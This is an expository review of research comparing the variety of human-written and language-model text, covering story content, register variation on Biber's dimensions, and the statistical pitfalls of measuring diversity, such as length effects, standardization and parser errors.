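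Another question is how well a model can code a story. Russell and colleagues checked 12 stories and found that Gemini's answers mostly agreed with those of two human readers. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, recoded 14 of the features in 400 of the model stories. For the protagonist's initiative, the new codes matched Gemini's in only 28.5% of the stories checked. With the new codes, the average distance between two models' stories from the same prompt rose from 0.138 to 0.320, so Gemini's coding may make model stories look more alike than they are. The new codes aren't necessarily better, since they began as AI-generated labels that one person reviewed.

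Sedaghat Payam mainly wanted to know how much of the models' similarity comes from sharing a prompt. Across 51,240 stories, two models' stories from the same prompt were about 41% closer than stories from different prompts with similar content. When the comparison included only very similar prompts, the figure fell to 25%, and in the recoded sample it fell from 38% to 19%. A shared prompt is supposed to produce some of this closeness, and only human stories from the same prompts could show whether people would converge less.

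### People and models with the same prompt

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) made that comparison on a smaller scale. It used 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each with two human stories of 200 to 300 words. The two stories were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer had much time to copy the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote two stories for each prompt. Thennal and Hatzel left out a base model because its stories were incoherent.

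Annotators read a reference story and two others written from the same prompt, then chose which of the two was closer to the reference in narrative. When a model wrote the reference, they chose a different model's story over a person's 91.1% of the time. When a person wrote the reference, they still chose the model's story over another person's 72.7% of the time, although only 11 sets of stories tested this.

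Thennal and Hatzel then automated the judgments. GPT-5 broke each story into themes, actions and outcomes, and a program compared the embeddings of these parts. This method agreed with the annotators 82% of the time. Over 53,240 sets of stories, a human reference was closer to a second human story than to a model's story only 30.8% of the time. When the reference was by a model, a second story by the same model was the closer one 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. The lowest figure was 62.6%, for an early version of a small OLMo model.

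These figures compare two different people with one model writing twice, which favors the conclusion that models repeat themselves. Comparisons between different models avoid this bias. When the reference story was by a model, a human story was closer to it than another model's story was in only 9.2% to 16.8% of cases. Models from different companies therefore told more similar stories than different people did.

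A person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's, possibly because models write something like an average story, as they seemed to do with journalism in the grammar study by Zamaraeva and colleagues. In a separate test, GPT-5 judged the other person's story to be closer 6.8% of the time against four leading models, but 50% of the time against small OLMo models. The leading models apparently come closest to what people write, but vary less.

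This is the best evidence that people's stories are more varied in content, but the stories are very short, and each human-written story had at least 100 upvotes. Readers may upvote surprising ideas, so popular stories could be more varied than typical ones.

### Emotional range

In their 2024 study, Zanotto and Aroyehun found that human texts contained more emotional language than model texts, especially words for negative emotions such as anger. But the texts' source was associated with only about 3% of the variation in their rank order. In the 2025 study, the overall difference mostly disappeared. People scored 0.38 for emotional language, ChatGPT 0.37 or 0.38, and GPT-4 0.37 or 0.39, depending on the decoding setting. Newer models still tended to use fewer negative words, but people no longer scored higher than every model.

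Both studies looked up words in a list of terms associated with emotions, which measures how much emotional language a text contains rather than the range of feelings it expresses. The method can also miss emotion that a writer implies. Russell and colleagues found that 81% of model stories mainly conveyed emotion through the body, compared with 38% of human stories. People more often named the feeling, and a list of emotion terms is more likely to include "afraid" than the words in "her chest tightened".

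## Do models change their style from one genre to another as people do?

Models change their style from one genre to another, but usually less than people do. Instruction-tuned models tend to write dense, noun-heavy prose whatever the genre, which suits an encyclopedia entry or a journal article better than a conversation or a student essay. Most of the evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, and few studies directly measure how style changes between genres.

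### Biber's dimensions

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber counted 67 features in texts from 15 written and 6 spoken registers of English. He reduced these counts to a few dimensions using factor analysis, which finds groups of features whose frequencies rise and fall together (Biber and Egbert, 2024, *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation*). Texts with many contractions, for example, also tend to have many uses of "you" and few nouns.

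The most important dimension runs from *involved* to *informational*. "I think you'd love it, because it's really funny" is involved. It has a verb of thinking with "that" left out, two contractions, several pronouns, a clause with "because" and the emphatic "really". "The film's principal attraction is the consistent quality of its humor" is informational, since it consists largely of nouns and the words that modify them. Biber and Egbert relate the involved features partly to interaction and partly to speed, since people talking in real time don't have time to condense their thoughts into noun phrases.

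To score a text, a program measures how many standard deviations each feature lies above or below its average. It then adds up the involved features and subtracts the informational ones. Here is an invented example with four features:

| Feature | Chat between friends | Grant report |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions (add) | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Verbs of thinking (add) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Nouns (subtract) | −2.0 | 1.5 |
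| Adjectives before nouns (subtract) | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Score | 6.5 | −4.0 |

The real scores use more than 20 features, so they cover a wider range. These are approximate averages from Biber's study:

| Register | Score |
|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 37 |
| Face-to-face conversations | 35 |
| Personal letters | 20 |
| Romance fiction | 4 |
| General fiction | −1 |
| Academic prose | −15 |
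| Official documents | −18 |

Register accounted for 84% of the variation in these scores, so the kind of text mattered far more on this dimension than who produced it.

Biber's other five dimensions work in the same way. The features below are among those with the largest weights in the list that Nieth and colleagues reproduce:

| Dimension | Features that raise the score |
|---|---|
| Narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she" |
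| Explicit reference | Relative clauses with "which", nominalizations, few adverbs of time and place |
| Persuasion | Infinitives, "will" and "would", "if" clauses |
| Abstract information | Passives, linking words such as "therefore" |
| Elaboration in real time | "That" clauses after verbs, "this" and "those" |

A model can get the style of every genre wrong and still change its style between genres as much as people do. On a scale where lower scores mean more informational language, people average about 35 in face-to-face conversation and −15 in academic prose, a difference of 50 points. Suppose Model A averages 25 and −25, while Model B averages 5 and −20. Both models are more informational than people in both genres, but only Model B changes its style less than people do, because its averages differ by 25 points while Model A's differ by 50.

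### A dense style in many genres

*Do LLMs write like humans?* used 12,000 English texts in six categories: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They gave the first passage to GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3, and asked each model for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared each continuation with the second human passage, counting 66 of Biber's features. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had a continuation by every model.

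GPT-4o differed from people by a wide margin on several features:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate divided by people's | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "leaning on his agility" | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he left surprised her" | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalization | "pollution", "development" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "calm and steady" | 1.9 | 0.81 |

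The effect size is the average gap between the paired human and model passages, divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. By the usual rule of thumb, an effect size above 0.8 is large. GPT-4o also used passives that don't mention who acted, such as "the window was broken", about half as often as people did. All four instruction-tuned models overused the constructions in the table, while the base models stayed much closer to human rates.

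The differences also appeared when the researchers repeated the procedure with 12,000 texts from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which covers eight registers. They trained programs on one collection to distinguish human passages from those of a particular model, and tested them on the other. The programs were typically 93% to 98% accurate.

GPT-4o wrote of a wrestling match: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The sentence has two participial clauses, which might suit a sports report. Variation between registers depends on whether a writer uses such clauses more in some kinds of text than in others. If a model uses them just as often in a podcast, a blog post and a research article, its writing in those genres may sound alike even though its sentences are elaborate. Johndrow, in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, quotes Alex Reinhart,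 who led the study, as saying that people adapt their style to the situation and that models "don't necessarily adapt".

The rates in the table are averages over all the genres, so they don't show whether GPT-4o behaves like Model A or Model B. GPT-4o could have the same average if it used participial clauses five times as often as people do in every genre, or if it used them at the same rate in every genre. In the first case, its rates would differ between genres by more clauses per thousand words than people's do.

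GPT-4o's vocabulary is stronger evidence that it uses one style across genres. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages and "amidst" in 27%. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did. Such words are out of place in most news stories and academic articles, though they may be unremarkable in a novel.

### Essays, encyclopedia entries and textbooks

Dentella and colleagues directly tested how style changes between two registers. They collected 50 argumentative essays by college students and the opening paragraphs of 50 Wikipedia entries, and in November 2023 had ChatGPT-3.5 write on the same topics. In one set of prompts, they simply asked for "a college argumentative essay" or "a Wikipedia article". In a second, longer set, they told ChatGPT to pretend to be a college student or asked for an encyclopedia page, and specified 1,000 words.

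The researchers measured the frequencies of 27 common function words, such as "the", "not" and "they", and used principal component analysis to find the two main patterns in them. Their test statistics show how well each pattern separates the registers. Dividing a statistic by 2,500, the number of ways to pair 50 essays with 50 entries, gives the share of pairs in which the essay scores higher. The table turns this share around for the second pattern, where essays score lower, so 50% always means no separation and 100% means complete separation:

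| Writer | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 92–94% |
| ChatGPT, plain prompts | 93% | 59% |
| ChatGPT, longer prompts | 52% | 60% |

People's essays and encyclopedia entries hardly overlap on either pattern. With the longer prompts, ChatGPT's essays and entries are almost indistinguishable on the first pattern. With the plain prompts, they are nearly as distinct as people's, so the wording of a request can greatly affect how much a model changes its style between genres. The longer prompts changed both the instructions and the requested length, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

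ChatGPT's texts were not unusually alike within each register. Dentella and colleagues measured the range covered by the middle half of the scores. On the first pattern, this range was about 1.6 for people's essays and 1.2 for ChatGPT's, but on the second it was 1.6 for people's and 2.1 for ChatGPT's. A model can therefore write essays that vary about as much as people's do and still write encyclopedia entries in much the same style as its essays.

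A separate analysis of grammatical features shows that ChatGPT's essays and entries were both similar to human Wikipedia entries in how densely they packed information. That density was therefore roughly right for the entries but wrong for the essays.

*Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* (2026) compared 100 texts by people with 100 by ChatGPT, split equally between journal articles and textbooks, in both biology and history. ChatGPT largely reproduced the style of journal articles. But its biology textbooks often had the dense, technical style of an article, whereas human textbook authors simplify their language for students.

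These comparisons don't quite show how much a single person changes style, because students wrote the essays that Dentella and colleagues used, while groups of volunteers wrote the Wikipedia entries. Part of the difference between the human registers may come from who wrote them, so a student asked to write an encyclopedia entry might not change style as much as these figures suggest. The fairest test would have the same people write in several registers and compare their changes with a model's.

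### Measuring distance in five registers

Nieth and colleagues compared more models and registers. The human texts were transcripts of spoken conversations, introductions to research papers on language technology, WikiHow guides, stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, and BBC news articles. Seven open instruction-tuned models (two versions each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, plus Apertus 70B) wrote corresponding texts from descriptions. For each register, the researchers compared 600 human texts with 600 from each model.

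They measured the difference with *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares two whole collections rather than just their averages. Each text is a point with one coordinate for each of Biber's 67 features. The first step is to convert the distance d between two texts into a similarity k:

k = exp(−d² / 2s²)

Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The constant s controls how fast it falls. Nieth and colleagues set it to a typical distance between human texts in the register. The squared discrepancy is then:

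MMD² = average k between human texts + average k between model texts − 2 × average k between a human and a model text

If the collections have the same mix of texts, a human text is as similar to the model texts as to other human texts, and the result is close to zero. The result is positive if the mixes differ, because texts are then more similar to others in their own collection.

An invented example with one feature shows why this is more informative than comparing averages. Two human texts score 0 and 2, two model texts both score 1, and s is 1. Both groups average 1. Counting each text's similarity to itself, the average similarity is 0.57 among the human texts, 1 among the model texts, and 0.61 between the two groups. The result is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35. MMD is above zero here because the model texts are more uniform, even though the averages are equal. But a difference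 in averages would also raise it, so a high MMD alone doesn't show that model texts vary less.

Two random samples of human texts differ slightly, and Nieth and colleagues expected chance alone to produce an MMD² of at most about 0.0025 in each register. Every model exceeded that limit in every register. A Qwen model came closest to people in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus came closest in research papers and WikiHow guides.

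A difference above this limit is unlikely to be due to chance, but readers might not notice it. The limit is also strict, because both human samples come from the same source. The news prompt asked for an article in "a British newspaper", but the human articles all came from the BBC. Articles by journalists at another organization might well exceed the limit too.

Relative to this baseline, the models did worst at conversation. A program that used only the 67 features could tell human from model conversations 98.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for WikiHow guides. All seven models wrote conversation in a less involved style than people do. The noun stacks that Clark and colleagues found in chat suggest a similar weakness in newer models.

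Part of this gap comes from the task. The human conversations were recordings of people talking, while the models had to write a conversation. A person asked to write one would also leave out many of the hesitations and vague phrases of real speech. Human-written dialogue would be a better comparison.

Individual features also suggest that the models reduce the contrast between registers. They used more ordinary nouns than people do in conversation, where people use few, and fewer than people do in research papers, where people use many. This is the pattern of Model B. However, the count excludes nominalizations, which almost every model overused in every register, so total noun use may not follow the same pattern.

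### Variation within each register

Nieth and colleagues separately tested whether the models' texts varied less than people's by adding up the variances of the 67 features. Within each register, they scaled every feature to have a variance of 1 in the human texts, so the total for people is about 67. In four of the five registers, the models' totals tended to be lower than people's. Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 8B were exceptions in research papers, where both fell within the range for human samples.

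In conversation, the models varied more than people. Rare features may explain some of this difference. The models used more pied piping, as in "the house in which she lived", which is unusual in casual speech. If a feature's standard deviation is 0.1 per thousand words in human conversations and 0.5 in a model's, its variance is 25 times the human variance. Because the total counts each feature's variance relative to the human variance, this feature adds as much as 25 features that vary equally in the model's conversations and in people's. A breakdown of the total by feature would show whether a few rare constructions produce the result.

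This test measures spread within a register, so it can't show how much a model changes between registers. Its results agree with Zanotto and Aroyehun's finding that the extra spread in human texts depends on the kind of text.

### Many models in English and Czech

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* tested 16 models on Biber's dimensions by having them continue human texts. For each dimension, the benchmark calculates:

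score = average difference between human and model continuations / standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human texts

People's style also changes within a text. The second parts of the English texts scored an average of 1.5 points lower on the involved dimension than the first parts, so they were slightly more informational.

Most models shifted the English texts further towards informational prose, and also towards explicit reference and away from abstract information. A dense style can score low on abstract information because the features counted as "abstract" are mainly passives and linking words, and GPT-4o used some passives only half as often as people. The features counted as explicit reference include nominalizations and phrases joined by "and", both of which GPT-4o overused.

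The models matched people fairly well on the narrative dimension, but similar scores can come from different mixes of features. Present participial clauses and the past tense both raise the narrative score. Most of the models that Nieth and colleagues tested used more of these clauses and less past tense than people did, so the two differences would partly cancel out in the score.

The models' style sometimes shifted more in some genres than in others. GPT-3.5's chat version differed from its text-completion version on the involved and narrative dimensions mainly in fiction, and only a little in news and academic texts. But giving the chat version a long set of ChatGPT instructions shifted all the genres by similar amounts, so its style changed without much changing the contrast between genres, as with Model A. A few continuations by the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 failed completely and all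 scored about −30 on the involved dimension, well below the average for official documents.

The benchmark also tested models in Czech, using eight dimensions that linguists had derived from 137 features of Czech texts. The shifts were much larger than in English. The benchmark combines the dimensions into one figure by squaring the scores, adding them up and taking the square root. In English, the best model, the base version of Llama 3.1, was about as close to the human continuations as the two parts of the human texts were to each other. The best result in Czech, from Claude 3 Opus, was nearly 40, only slightly below the worst results in English.

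These figures probably exaggerate the difference between the languages. A standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so the same shift scores higher in a larger collection. With 500 texts, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations on one dimension scores 40, and with 2,000 texts it would score 80. Human style also varied less in the Czech texts, and the Czech scores add up eight dimensions rather than six. Still, some models shifted significantly on all eight Czech dimensions, while none did on all six English ones, and other models couldn't write usable Czech.

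Some models did not shift the texts far, and the benchmark paper concludes that models can imitate a range of genres "fairly successfully". In their related paper on the collections, Milička and colleagues add that there is no single "AI language", because each model shifts texts in its own way. Changing the randomness of decoding made no systematic difference to these results.

### Continuing a text or working from a description

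A model that continues a text has already been given 500 words in the right style, so if it still drifts towards dense prose, the cause can't be a lack of information about the genre. The instruction-tuned models' overuse of participial clauses is therefore strong evidence that they have difficulty keeping to another style. Matching the style is less informative, because the model may only be copying the passage's style.

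Giving the model a description tests whether it can choose a suitable style itself, which is closer to what people ask of chatbots. Failure is harder to interpret in this case, partly because the model has less information about the occasion than the people had. A model that can identify the situation may also still treat "write a conversation" as a request for polished dialogue.

Nieth and colleagues tested whether examples would help by adding up to three human texts from the same register to the prompts. The examples usually made little difference, although Llama 3.1 8B came much closer to people in stories and news. Even with three examples, no model came within the human range, so a lack of information about the register is unlikely to fully explain the gap between models and people.

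The method also limits which models a study can test. Base models can continue a passage but seldom follow a description, so the studies based on descriptions leave them out. The best results in English came from a base model continuing human texts, and it is unclear how much of that success is due to the model rather than the method. For instruction-tuned models, researchers could separate the two by giving the same models both tasks in the same registers.

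## Why do the results change with the features measured?

People may vary more than models on one feature and less on another. When a study combines several features into one score, some can also count far more than others. Text length usually counts the most, and if the study doesn't adjust for differences in scale, the score can measure little else.

### One set of essays, different answers

The 360 essays that Kendro and colleagues collected support opposite conclusions, depending on the measure. The table gives the standard deviations:

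| Measure | 240 people | Four models together | Each model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats within 20 words | 4.14 | 1.98 | 1.11–1.21 |
| Different words per 50 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 0.57–0.81 |
| Words in the essay | 33.26 | 88.51 | 34.48–83.58 |
| Different words in the essay | 20.03 | 49.35 | 13.36–39.71 |

Human writing is about twice as varied as model writing when measured by repeated words, but less than half as varied when measured by length.

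Part of the disagreement comes from pooling four models that differ from one another. Differences between the models account for about 85% of their combined variance in the number of different words per 50 words, and about 65% of their variance in length. Each model alone is far more consistent than people on the first two measures. On length, three of the four models vary about as much as people do, and o4-mini varies much more. Pooling the eight groups of people has almost no effect on the vocabulary measures, because the groups have nearly the same averages.

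The task's 250-word minimum also reduced the variation in length among the human essays. They averaged 273 words, so many people evidently stopped soon after reaching the minimum. Without it, some would probably have written much less. The shortest model essay had 284 words, so the minimum hardly affected the models. In the eight domains that Zanotto and Aroyehun studied in 2025, human texts varied in length almost three times as much as ChatGPT's.

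Even the clearest result in the table, for repeated words, depends on whether we measure variation relative to the average. People averaged 16.39 and models 6.87. A score that can't fall below zero has less room to vary when its average is low, so we can adjust for this by dividing each standard deviation by the average. This gives 25% for people and 29% for the four models together, so the models vary more by this measure, even though their raw standard deviation is lower. Single models range from 13% to 23% and groups of people from 19% to 30%, so a typical model still varies less than a typical group, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw standard deviations.

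### Two measures of style that disagree

Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025) reached different conclusions when they applied two methods to the same texts. Using the ten features they list, they found that human texts varied more than model texts and that poetry was the most variable domain. When they used style embeddings instead, chat models varied about as much as people, and poetry was among the least variable domains. Wikipedia was the most variable domain by this measure when they considered only human texts.

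The embeddings come from StyleDistance, a model trained to place texts of similar style close together regardless of topic. It turns each text into 768 numbers. Zanotto and Aroyehun reduced these to ten with principal component analysis, to match the number of listed features, and then calculated the spread as before.

The researchers argue that the results differ because one method uses explicit features and the other a learned representation. That is surely true, but it doesn't explain why poetry moves from one end of the ranking towards the other. They leave the question of which features the embeddings respond to for future research. They also attribute the chat models' human-like variability to training on human feedback, and suggest that newer models vary little on the listed features because developers trained them on model-generated text. The first explanation has some support, since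 the chat models varied more in style than the non-chat versions of the same models, but chat training involves more than human feedback. The second is untested, because the study didn't compare models trained with and without model-generated text.

Length may explain more of the difference between the results. Human poems varied greatly in length, which would raise their spread on the listed features. Style embeddings are probably much less sensitive to length, so a two-page poem and a short one in the same style would have similar embeddings.

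The reduction to ten numbers could also hide some human variation. People wrote only one in 35 of the texts, so if Zanotto and Aroyehun applied the reduction to all the texts together, it would mostly have kept the ways model texts vary. A writing habit that differs a lot between people but hardly at all between model texts could then have disappeared from the comparison.

### Why units matter

Suppose two texts differ by 100 words in length and by 0.1 in type-token ratio. The Euclidean distance between them is:

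√(100² + 0.1²) = √10,000.01 ≈ 100.00005

The ratio ranges only from 0 to 1, while lengths can reach the hundreds, so even a large difference in the ratio, such as 0.1, adds almost nothing to the distance.

*Standardization* corrects for this by dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 200 words and 0.05, the two differences become 0.5 and 2, and the distance is:

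√(0.5² + 2²) = √4.25 ≈ 2.06

The type-token ratio now accounts for 94% of the squared distance, and length for only 6%.

The results also depend on which texts supply the standard deviations. If we standardized human and model texts separately, every feature would have a variance of 1 in both groups, and any difference in spread would disappear. Nieth and colleagues avoided this by scaling each feature to its variation in human texts, so a total above or below the human one means that the model's texts vary more or less than human texts.

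Zanotto and Aroyehun's 2025 paper doesn't mention this step. If they used the raw values, text length would make up more than 99% of the total variance of the human texts, and the chart of "linguistic variability" would almost entirely show variation in length.

The published standard errors allow a rough test of how much this matters. The figures are precise enough to use for six of the ten features: text length, sentence length, dependency depth, dependency length, and the variety of verb and noun forms. The table shows the square root of these features' combined variance as a percentage of the human value. All the models here ran without a repetition penalty.

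| Source | Raw units | Scaled to human variation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4, sampling | 30 | 58 |
| ChatGPT, sampling | 35 | 69 |
| Llama 2 Chat, sampling | 20 | 75 |
| GPT-2, sampling | 33 | 102 |
| Cohere, greedy | 34 | about 980 |

In raw units, every model varies at most about a third as much as people. After scaling, the three chat models at the top still vary less than people, but the gap is much smaller, and Llama 2 Chat moves from last place to ahead of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. GPT-2 varies about as much as people. Length therefore affects the size of the gap between people and the chat models but doesn't entirely explain it.

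### When the parser fails

Cohere's score of 980 is almost certainly a measurement error. It comes from dependency length, whose standard deviation is about 17 in Cohere's texts and 0.7 in human texts. Cohere's average is only 2.8, so most of its texts must be ordinary and a few must have enormous values. The parser may have treated a long list, or a stretch of text without periods, as a single sentence.

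In raw units, text length outweighs dependency length and hides the effect of a few bad parses. Standardization gives dependency length the same weight as the other features, so those parses dominate the result. A measure that ignores extreme values, such as the range covered by the middle half of the texts, would avoid this.

Smaller errors also matter, since they add to the measured variation. If they are unrelated to the true values:

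measured variance = true variance + variance of the errors

Suppose human and model texts both have a true standard deviation of 1, but parsing errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 in human texts and 0.3 in model texts. The measured standard deviations would be √1.64, or about 1.28, for human texts and √1.09, or about 1.04, for model texts. Human texts would appear to vary about 23% more, even though the true variation is the same.

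Human and model texts cause different problems for a parser. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), which compared texts from 16 data sets in nine languages, notes that human texts contain typos, grammatical errors and hashtags, while model texts often contain bullet points and formatting symbols. Either can cause errors in a parser designed for ordinary sentences, so the direction of the bias will depend on the genre and on how the researchers cleaned the texts.

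### How much of the 2024 result is length?

In the 2024 study by Zanotto and Aroyehun, human texts averaged 706 tokens and ChatGPT texts averaged 412. The principal components summarized 250 features, many of them totals that rise with length, such as the number of verbs in a text. Even if human and ChatGPT texts varied in length by the same percentage, the human totals would be about 1.7 times as spread out because the human texts were longer.

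The features were almost certainly on a common scale, so scaling probably isn't the problem here. Otherwise, a few features with very large values, such as the number of characters, would have dominated the first component, and it would have captured nearly all the variance instead of less than a fifth. But standardizing the number of verbs doesn't turn it into a rate. A text with twice as many words will still tend to have twice as many verbs.

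The study's classifier gives some idea of how much the totals mattered. Zanotto and Aroyehun list the 36 features that most influenced its decisions about who or what wrote a text, and 16 of them are totals. The three that pointed most strongly to a human author were the numbers of sentences, prepositions and different words, all of which increase with a text's length.

If the 2024 texts varied in length as the 2025 ones did, scores on features that simply track length would be spread about three times as widely for people as for ChatGPT, or about eight times if the scores are based on squared distances. The ratio reported for Wikipedia is 63, which would correspond to about eight in unsquared distances. Length could explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it, unless the Wikipedia articles varied in length far more than the texts in the later study.

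Zanotto and Aroyehun suggest that people vary less in scientific abstracts because the genre has strict conventions. But abstracts are also short whether people or models write them, so their length could also explain the result. Researchers could separate the two explanations by cutting all the texts to the same length and repeating the analysis. Nieth and colleagues did cut their texts, and in four of their five registers people still tended to vary more than models.

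### Counting one property several times

Using more features doesn't necessarily make a comparison more complete, because many of them overlap. Suppose we describe each text by its number of words, syllables and characters, plus its dependency depth, and standardize all four. If one text is one standard deviation higher than another on every feature, the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Length accounts for three quarters of that distance, even though we weighted the features equally.

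The 2024 study seems to have counted some properties twice. Its software calculates the type-token ratio in two ways, one that counts "run" and "running" as the same word and one that counts them separately. For each of the three models where the ratio was influential, the classifier gave both versions exactly the same weight. The same is true of another pair of ratios, calculated from logarithms. The most likely explanation is that the two versions in each pair had identical values for every text.

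Principal component analysis doesn't remove this bias, because several features that measure the same property create a strong shared direction of variation. Researchers can instead choose one feature from each overlapping group, or report separate results for length, vocabulary, syntax and meaning.

A large set of features is more useful for finding differences that hold across many kinds of text. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, tested 284 features on texts by 30 models in ten domains. They trained classifiers on some models or domains and tested them on others. Many features that earlier researchers had proposed as signs of model text depended heavily on the context. Measures of lexical richness were the exception and remained reliable across model families and domains. This suggests that vocabulary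 is a safer basis for general claims than most other features. However, a feature can separate two groups simply because their averages differ, so the result doesn't show which group varies more.

### Length can mislead, but it is also real variation

Peer reviews provide a recent example of how length affects a simple vocabulary measure. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared reviews of research papers by people and by 12 models. The human reviews averaged 155 words and had a type-token ratio of 0.73. The models' reviews averaged 194 to 516 words, with ratios of 0.57 to 0.70. The study concludes that the models used a less diverse vocabulary.

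This conclusion doesn't hold for the longest reviews. Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews averaged 516 words, and their ratio was at least 0.57. We can use Heaps' law to estimate the ratio for a human review of that length. The estimate is 0.57 with an exponent of 0.8, which makes the ratio fall slowly, and 0.40 with an exponent of 0.5. Claude's vocabulary was therefore at least about as varied as people's.

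The uncorrected measure was less misleading for Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote the shortest model reviews, at 194 words, yet had the lowest ratio, 0.57. A human review of that length would score between 0.65 and 0.70, so length explains between about a fifth and a half of the gap. The rest suggests that Llama's vocabulary really was less varied, though the uncorrected measure exaggerated the difference.

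But length shouldn't always be removed. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* lists length, structure, style and sentiment among the ways human texts vary substantially. If one person answers a question in a sentence and another in a page, a study that cuts both answers to 50 words would miss a real difference. Researchers often set the length themselves, though, through the wording of a prompt or a limit on a model's output, and variation in length is meaningful only when people and models were equally free to choose it.

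### A human lead that depends on the formula

Results can change even when two measures use the same word counts. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) asked whether models could replace people in market research that uses open-ended associations. Their human participants, 173 students at a state university in the southeastern United States, wrote up to four words or impressions for each of five American cities, such as Nashville and Las Vegas. They also completed a reply beginning "Yes, I…" in a friend's conversation about a trip there, once for a great trip and once for a terrible one.

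France and Albinsson gave the same tasks to six models, including ChatGPT 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, and prompted them to answer as college students from the same region. They varied the prompt and the temperature, which, when raised, makes a model choose less probable words more often. They collected about 173 answers for each combination. To compare the models with people, they picked two settings for each model, one likely to produce uniform answers and one likely to produce diverse ones.

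One of their measures is *normalized entropy*, the entropy of the words divided by the highest value possible for a vocabulary of that size. It reaches 1 when every word is equally common. The other is Simpson's index, here the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same. An invented example with two collections of 200 words shows how they can disagree:

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
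| Commonest words | One word, 60 times | Ten words, 16 times each |
| Other words | 70 words, twice each | 40 words, once each |
| Normalized entropy | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Chance of a match | 0.097 | 0.065 |

Collection A is more diverse by normalized entropy because all but one of its words are equally frequent, but Collection B is more diverse by Simpson's index because no single word dominates it.

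The students' answers had the highest normalized entropy in both conversation tasks and the second highest in the word task, behind Gemini's more diverse setting. Their scores on Simpson's index were only average in all three tasks. France and Albinsson suggest that people use a broad and fairly even vocabulary but share a few obvious associations with each city, which raises the chance of a match.

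Length may also contribute, since the students' answers were among the shortest. Normalized entropy stays high in a small collection because most words have had little chance to recur. A collection with no repeated words would score 1, the maximum. Simpson's index depends much less on the size of the collection, so the students' average score on it may be more reliable.

The ranking of the models also changed with the feature measured. Across all the settings, ChatGPT 5.1 had a lower type-token ratio than Gemini and fewer words that occurred only once, but its entropy was higher and its words were less concentrated. ChatGPT 5.1 also wrote much longer answers, which would lower its type-token ratio.

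Some of Gemini's diversity came from invented adjectives. France and Albinsson examined the words Gemini used in the setting whose diversity scores were closest to the students', and found terms like "walletemptying", "gumboscented" and "bachelorettepacked". They conclude that such compounds, rather than a wider range of topics, seem to account for its varied vocabulary. They probably added to the effect by removing punctuation, which turned a hyphenated phrase such as "gumbo-scented" into a new word, even though "gumbo" and "scented" might each have appeared elsewhere.

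### Which people?

The result also depends on which human writers the model is compared with. Journalists have editors and a house style, students are still learning to write, and paid volunteers may want to finish quickly. A model's writing could easily be more varied than one group's and less varied than another's.

In the essays by Kendro and colleagues, the choice of which people to recruit would hardly have affected the vocabulary results, because all the human groups scored so similarly, but it would have affected the results for variation in length. Among people with doctorates, the standard deviation in length was 52 words for those who spoke English as a first language and 17 for those who didn't. GPT-4's was 38. A study that recruited only the first-language speakers would therefore have found that people vary more in length than GPT-4, while one that recruited only the others would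 have found that people vary less. Each group had 30 people, so a few very long essays could have produced much of this difference, which is another reason not to rely on a single small group.

Research abstracts written by people can be about as similar to one another in content as a model's, although studies usually find model text more uniform. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that human-written abstracts were slightly more alike than model-generated ones, with an average homogeneity score of 0.101 against 0.098. The difference was statistically significant, but it is less than a tenth of either group's standard deviation, so it is effectively a tie. Researchers learn to write abstracts to a common pattern, which leaves little room for a model to be more uniform. The human abstracts varied slightly more in length, with a standard deviation of 52 tokens against 47.

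The right comparison depends on the question. To find out whether a chatbot would make student essays more uniform, researchers need essays by students like those who would use it, not articles from the *New York Times*. In *Comparing the humanness of machine-generated and human-authored text*, a review of 17 papers, Toney, Bode and colleagues (2026) note that what counts as human-like depends on who is judging, can change over time, and may differ between language communities.

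### What a sound comparison reports

A sound comparison gives the average and spread of each feature before combining any of them. Kendro and colleagues do this in their appendix and include the lowest and highest values, so readers can see the effect of the 250-word minimum. The figures also need enough decimal places. In Zanotto and Aroyehun's table of averages, the standard errors for four of the ten features mostly round to 0.001, so readers can't tell whether people or models vary more on them.

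Each model needs its own row, because pooling models can hide how consistent each one is. Human authors also need their own rows when their identities are known, because comparing a model with a group of writers is different from comparing it with a single writer.

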